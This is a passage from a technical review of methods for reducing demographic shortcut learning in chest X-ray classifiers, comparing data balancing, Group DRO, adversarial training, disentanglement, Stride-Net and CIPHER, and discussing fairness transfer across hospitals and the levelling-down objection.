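The findings are therefore compatible. Removing race linearly may do little to equalise how well a classifier ranks patients within each group, while removing age changes which patients fall below the threshold. Neither finding settles whether erasure makes diagnosis fairer. Researchers could test this by removing age, sex and race one at a time from the same embeddings and reporting AUROC, missed disease and false alarms for every group.

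Askari and Golnari report how often the models classified sick patients as healthy, but not the false-alarm rate. If erasure raised the disease scores of all young patients, some healthy ones would also have crossed the threshold and become false alarms. A hospital could get much the same result without changing the embedding by using a lower threshold for patients under 40. Erasure is worth the lost accuracy only if it lets the model detect more disease than the lower threshold would, at the same false-alarm rate.

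## Retraining the model, and what happens at another hospital

Erasure edits an embedding without changing the network. A developer who has the training images can also retrain the network in a way that makes a proxy less useful or less available to it. The effect on patients at other hospitals may differ, because a proxy's connection to a disease can depend on who comes to a hospital and how its staff take X-rays.

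### Four ways to train against a proxy

The simplest way is to balance the data, but equal numbers of patients from each group are not enough. In the worked example on withholding an attribute, the two groups were the same size, but the model still gained from a proxy because 40% of one group and 10% of the other were sick. The developer also has to balance the diagnosis within each group, for instance by repeating images until sick and healthy patients are equally common in each. Then 80% of the patients with the sign of disease are sick in either group, and the proxy adds nothing. Reweighing, which worked well on the artificial brain scans, does much the same without repeating images. The scores now reflect an artificial disease rate, so the developer has to recalibrate them before anyone reads them as risks.

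*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, trains for whichever group the network handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define a group as one combination of label and attribute, such as women with an effusion, and choose the network's weights θ to solve

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one image. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a small group has little effect on it. Group DRO needs the patients' attributes during training but not afterwards.

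Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. Worst-group accuracy on new photographs was 41.1% with both ordinary training and Group DRO. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorising, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with Group DRO. Average accuracy with the penalty was about two percentage points lower for Group DRO than for ordinary training.

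In *adversarial training*, a second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the embedding while the network tries to make it fail. In the form given by Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, the objective is

min_{θ,ψ} max_φ [L_disease(θ, ψ) − λ L_attribute(θ, φ)]

The weights θ produce the embedding, ψ make the diagnosis and φ belong to the adversary. The adversary increases the expression by lowering its loss, L_attribute. The network decreases it by diagnosing well and by raising L_attribute. A larger λ gives more importance to hiding the attribute. Developers usually solve this with gradient reversal, the same technique that shortcut testing uses to vary encoding.

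*Disentanglement* keeps the attribute but tries to confine it. The network splits its embedding into two parts, z₁ and z₂, and predicts the disease from z₁ and the attribute from z₂. Training minimises

L_disease(z₁) + L_attribute(z₂) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

up to a constant factor, where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The diagnosis uses only z₁.

### A benchmark with a planted link

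Müller and Berens compared most of these methods on pleural effusion in CheXpert. They selected training images so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them, then tested the models on images with no such link and on images with the link reversed. They also measured how often a simple classifier could correctly predict sex from the part of the embedding used for the diagnosis; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

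| Training | AUROC, no link | AUROC, link reversed | Sex predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversarial and balancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Disentanglement (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
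| Disentanglement (maximum mean discrepancy) | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |

The drop between the two AUROC columns indirectly measures reliance on sex, because a model that ignored sex would do about equally well on both sets. By this measure, balancing alone did almost as well as any other method, although the model's embedding still contained a fair amount of information about sex. Adding disentanglement removed most of that information but raised the AUROC by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. The paper concludes that the combination mitigates shortcuts better than balancing alone. This is true for its retinal scans with an artificial filter, where the combination raised the AUROC under reversal from 0.90 to 0.98, but not for its X-rays. Training on the X-rays also took 52 minutes with the mutual information method, compared with two minutes for balancing.

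The poor result for maximum mean discrepancy may come from the way the benchmark uses it. The penalty compares the distribution of z₁ with that of z₂, which does not measure whether they depend on each other. If z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, the penalty would be about zero even though the two would be completely dependent.

Balancing only an early stage of training may achieve little. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained some of their networks on equal numbers of images from five racial categories. Within hospitals, the typical gap in false positive rates between racial groups was 0.096 with these networks, 0.089 with networks pretrained on the natural mix and 0.093 with a network that had random weights. These similar gaps suggest that pretraining was not the source. They don't contradict the benchmark, because the classifiers on top still learned from unbalanced data and the researchers had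 not balanced the medical findings within each group.

### Training 3,456 models in Boston

A planted link of 95% is much stronger than most links between a disease and a patient's sex or race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) tested the methods on the links in real collections. Its first author, Yuzhe Yang, also led the CheXzero study. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR for four labels ("No Finding", effusion, collapsed lung and enlarged heart) and four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together). They used six training methods, including resampling, Group DRO and two forms of adversarial training. They trained each combination with 12 settings and three random starting points, for a total of 3,456 models. They also trained smaller sets of models on CheXpert, photographs of skin lesions and retinal photographs.

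For "No Finding", the gap in missed disease is the difference between two groups' underdiagnosis rates. For the other labels, it is the difference in the share of cases missed. The gap was as large as 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. In retinal photographs, it was 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but only 3 points between the sexes. In skin images, the gaps were under 2 points.

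Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps:

| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that these correlations confirm the use of demographic shortcuts. The correlations are strong, but the models differed in more than how they encode demographics, so shortcut testing is better evidence that a model relies on demographic information.

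On new patients from Boston, retraining worked well. For enlarged hearts, the ordinary model's gap between the youngest and oldest patients was about 20 points, and the best models with Group DRO or adversarial training almost closed it at a similar AUROC. But among the "No Finding" models, those with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger gaps between groups in calibration error, which is how far the scores were from the true risks. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. Theory predicts this conflict between equalized odds and calibration by group.

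### The same models at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on five other chest X-ray collections: CheXpert, two from Bethesda in Maryland, one from Alicante in Spain and one from Hanoi in Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere. Fairness in Boston was a less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and those elsewhere was positive but below 0.5. The correlation ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race.

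So fairness in Boston was a useful guide in about half of the cases, and a developer could not have known which cases without outside data. Even that may be an overestimate, because the researchers chose a new threshold for each dataset, and a hospital can do this only if it has its own labelled images.

Some of the gaps on outside data may also reflect differences between hospitals, because the researchers merged the five collections for this comparison. Patients over 80 make up 22.6% of the Spanish collection but only 0.9% of the larger one from Bethesda, so an age gap in the merged data could partly be a gap between those two collections. Lotfinia and colleagues show that this can happen with race. When they pooled patients from all hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 of 117 models, but no model showed a significant difference within Boston or Stanford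 alone.

If fairness at the training hospital is a poor guide to fairness elsewhere, a developer with no outside data needs another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection criteria across 42 combinations of outside collection, label and attribute, after excluding models with a much lower AUROC than the best ordinary one. The best criterion was how little a model's embedding revealed about the attribute, measured by a probe's accuracy. On average, choosing the model that revealed the least led to smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, the adversarial one that hides the attribute across all patients did best.

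The reported p-value for the comparison of criteria is about 10⁻⁹⁴. A rank test on 42 cases can't produce a p-value that small, so the researchers probably ran the test on their 1,000 random resamples of the data. The p-value is therefore weak evidence of how large or dependable the benefit is.

Still, the finding makes sense, because a model that encodes little about a patient's age can't rely on it much at a hospital where age relates differently to the disease. It also fits the proof by Jones and colleagues, which applies only when the training and test data match. But while low encoding can help in choosing between models, it doesn't guarantee that the chosen model will be fair at any one hospital.

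### Why a fix can fail elsewhere

Yang and colleagues break an outside gap into parts:

gap elsewhere = gap at home + change for group 1 − change for group 2

For example, a "No Finding" model trained at Stanford had rates of missed disease for men and women that differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. A developer who looked only at the Stanford results would have seen almost no gap to correct.

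One cause of such unequal changes is that a proxy's links can differ between hospitals. The earlier hypothetical model, which detected more disease in bedside X-rays than in standing ones, had a gap of 8 percentage points between groups. It would have no gap at a hospital where sick patients in both groups had bedside X-rays equally often. Petersen and colleagues point out that equal error rates, like an invariant embedding, are a property of a model on a particular dataset. The link between the proxy and the disease can also change, because a bedside X-ray is a clue to serious illness only where staff reserve the portable machine for patients who can't stand.

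Another cause is that the model may switch to a different proxy. Müller and Berens cite a widely used set of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from one source. Models trained on it could recognise the source from side markers, annotations or the borders of the image, and a model that can no longer use one of these may use the others instead. Similarly, balancing the data by sex may leave a link between the disease and the X-ray machine. The gap between men and women could then close at the original hospital but reappear wherever the sexes differ in how often they are X-rayed on that machine.

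Prevalence also varies between hospitals. About 39% of the Stanford images have an effusion label, compared with 20% in Boston and 6% in Alicante. If only the prevalence changed, and not the severity of disease, a model with a fixed threshold would keep its sensitivity and false positive rate. But its positive results would be correct less often where fewer patients are sick, as in the worked example. A model that had learned to estimate risk from signs of age or race would also apply disease rates from the old hospital to patients at the new one.

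These causes usually occur together. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) argues that whether a fix works depends on which parts of the data change, and proposes statistical tests to identify them. In its two medical applications, some of the changes were more complex than researchers often assume.

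### Stride-Net and CIPHER

*Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with a form of disentanglement. The network divides an X-ray into patches and learns to keep those whose embeddings best match the embedding of the diagnosis's name, which comes from a language model trained on medical text. An adversary tries to predict race or sex from the patches the network keeps.

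They tested Stride-Net on "No Finding" and scored fairness with two ratios, both ideally 1. The first is the worst group's accuracy divided by the best group's. The second does the same with the share of true cases found, averaged over the classes. Each cell in the table gives the result for an ordinary network of the same type, then for Stride-Net.

| Collection and groups | Accuracy | Accuracy ratio | True-case ratio |
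|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.772 → 0.805 | 0.943 → 0.922 | 0.767 → 0.870 |
| CheXpert, race | 0.853 → 0.875 | 0.938 → 0.927 | 0.751 → 0.803 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race and sex | 0.780 → 0.806 | 0.761 → 0.879 | 0.377 → 0.705 |
| CheXpert, race and sex | 0.889 → 0.909 | 0.837 → 0.897 | 0.433 → 0.466 |

Accuracy rose in every case but became slightly less equal between racial groups. In CheXpert, the true-case ratio for race and sex together remained below one half. Another table in the paper gives Stride-Net's accuracy for race in CheXpert as 0.903, not 0.875.

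The paper also reports better overall results than two earlier "methods", but one is the 2021 underdiagnosis study, which measured gaps and didn't propose a way to reduce them. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) describes the other, CheXclusion, as an audit too. A chart does place Stride-Net ahead of several debiasing methods, including Group DRO. However, the researchers never probed the embedding, so it isn't clear how much information about race they removed. One term in the loss, as written, rewards an embedding from which a classifier can predict the attribute, while another penalises such an embedding.

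CIPHER, by Jia and colleagues, changes the training images instead of the objective. A diffusion model produces new images in four ways, each of which targets different causal routes from the attribute to the image:

- It generates images of a disease with no mention of the patient's attributes.
- It generates images of the same disease in patients with different attributes.
- It edits the attribute in a real image and keeps the disease.
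- It edits the disease in a real image and keeps the attribute.

The researchers mixed these images with an equal number of real ones, trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert Plus, and tested it on that dataset and on 8,347 images from MIMIC-CXR. They compared it with a network whose extra images came only from the first method.

| Test | Change in average AUROC | Reduction in AUROC gap, age | Reduction in AUROC gap, race |
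|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert Plus | +0.003 | 0.019 (22%) | 0.013 (33%) |
| MIMIC-CXR | +0.001 | 0.038 (36%) | 0.028 (44%) |

The gaps narrowed more at the other hospital than at the original one, which is encouraging. But one outside hospital is a small sample, and the gap is the difference between the best and worst of several groups (seven for age), so it is sensitive to chance. Jia and colleagues also used only posteroanterior X-rays, which removes X-ray view as a proxy, one of those most likely to cause trouble at other hospitals. They report a 62% reduction in the gap between skin tones on photographs of skin lesions, but the generator had trained on that whole collection, which would include the test images.

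| Study | Outside hospitals | Encoding | Reliance | Gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Five collections | Yes | Only through a correlation | Missed disease, calibration |
| Müller and Berens | None | Yes | Indirectly, by reversing a link | Not reported |
| Rashid and colleagues | None | No | No | Accuracy, true cases found |
| Jia and colleagues | One collection | No | No | AUROC |

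None of these studies changed the attribute in a patient's image to see whether the retrained model's diagnosis stayed the same. Jia and colleagues had a generator that could produce such images but used it only for training.

### The levelling-down objection

If a model detects 90% of sick patients in one group and 80% in another, a developer can close the gap by making it miss 10 more of every 100 sick patients in the first group, which helps nobody in the second. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this *levelling down* and traces it to fairness measures that reward equality regardless of how a model achieved it. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) points out that a classifier that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

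Zhang and colleagues trained networks on two chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with penalties for unequal scores between groups, and gradually strengthened the penalties. The gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate eventually disappeared, but AUROC and calibration became much worse. No group did better overall at any point, since any gain in sensitivity came with more false positives. Methods that aim to help the worst-off group, including Group DRO, did not beat giving each group equal weight.

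That seems to conflict with the small losses that Yang and colleagues found in Boston. The results probably differ mainly because Yang and colleagues looked for the best compromise among thousands of models, while Zhang and colleagues showed what happens as one penalty grows. A mild penalty may mostly redistribute errors, but a strong one can remove information the diagnosis needs. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge the danger of levelling down.

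The objection is much weaker when the model has learned a false association. In the benchmark with a planted link between sex and effusion, balancing raised the AUROC for effusion from 0.79 to 0.88 even on images where the two were unrelated, because the network had to learn what fluid looks like. The objection is also weaker against a worst-group objective, because harming the group that is already better off can't improve it.

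*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends raising the performance of the worst-off group instead, but states that there is no definitive way to do it. More images from that group or better labels may help. Whatever the method, a developer should report sensitivity and false positive rate for every group before and after retraining, because a smaller gap between groups doesn't by itself show whether any patient is better off.
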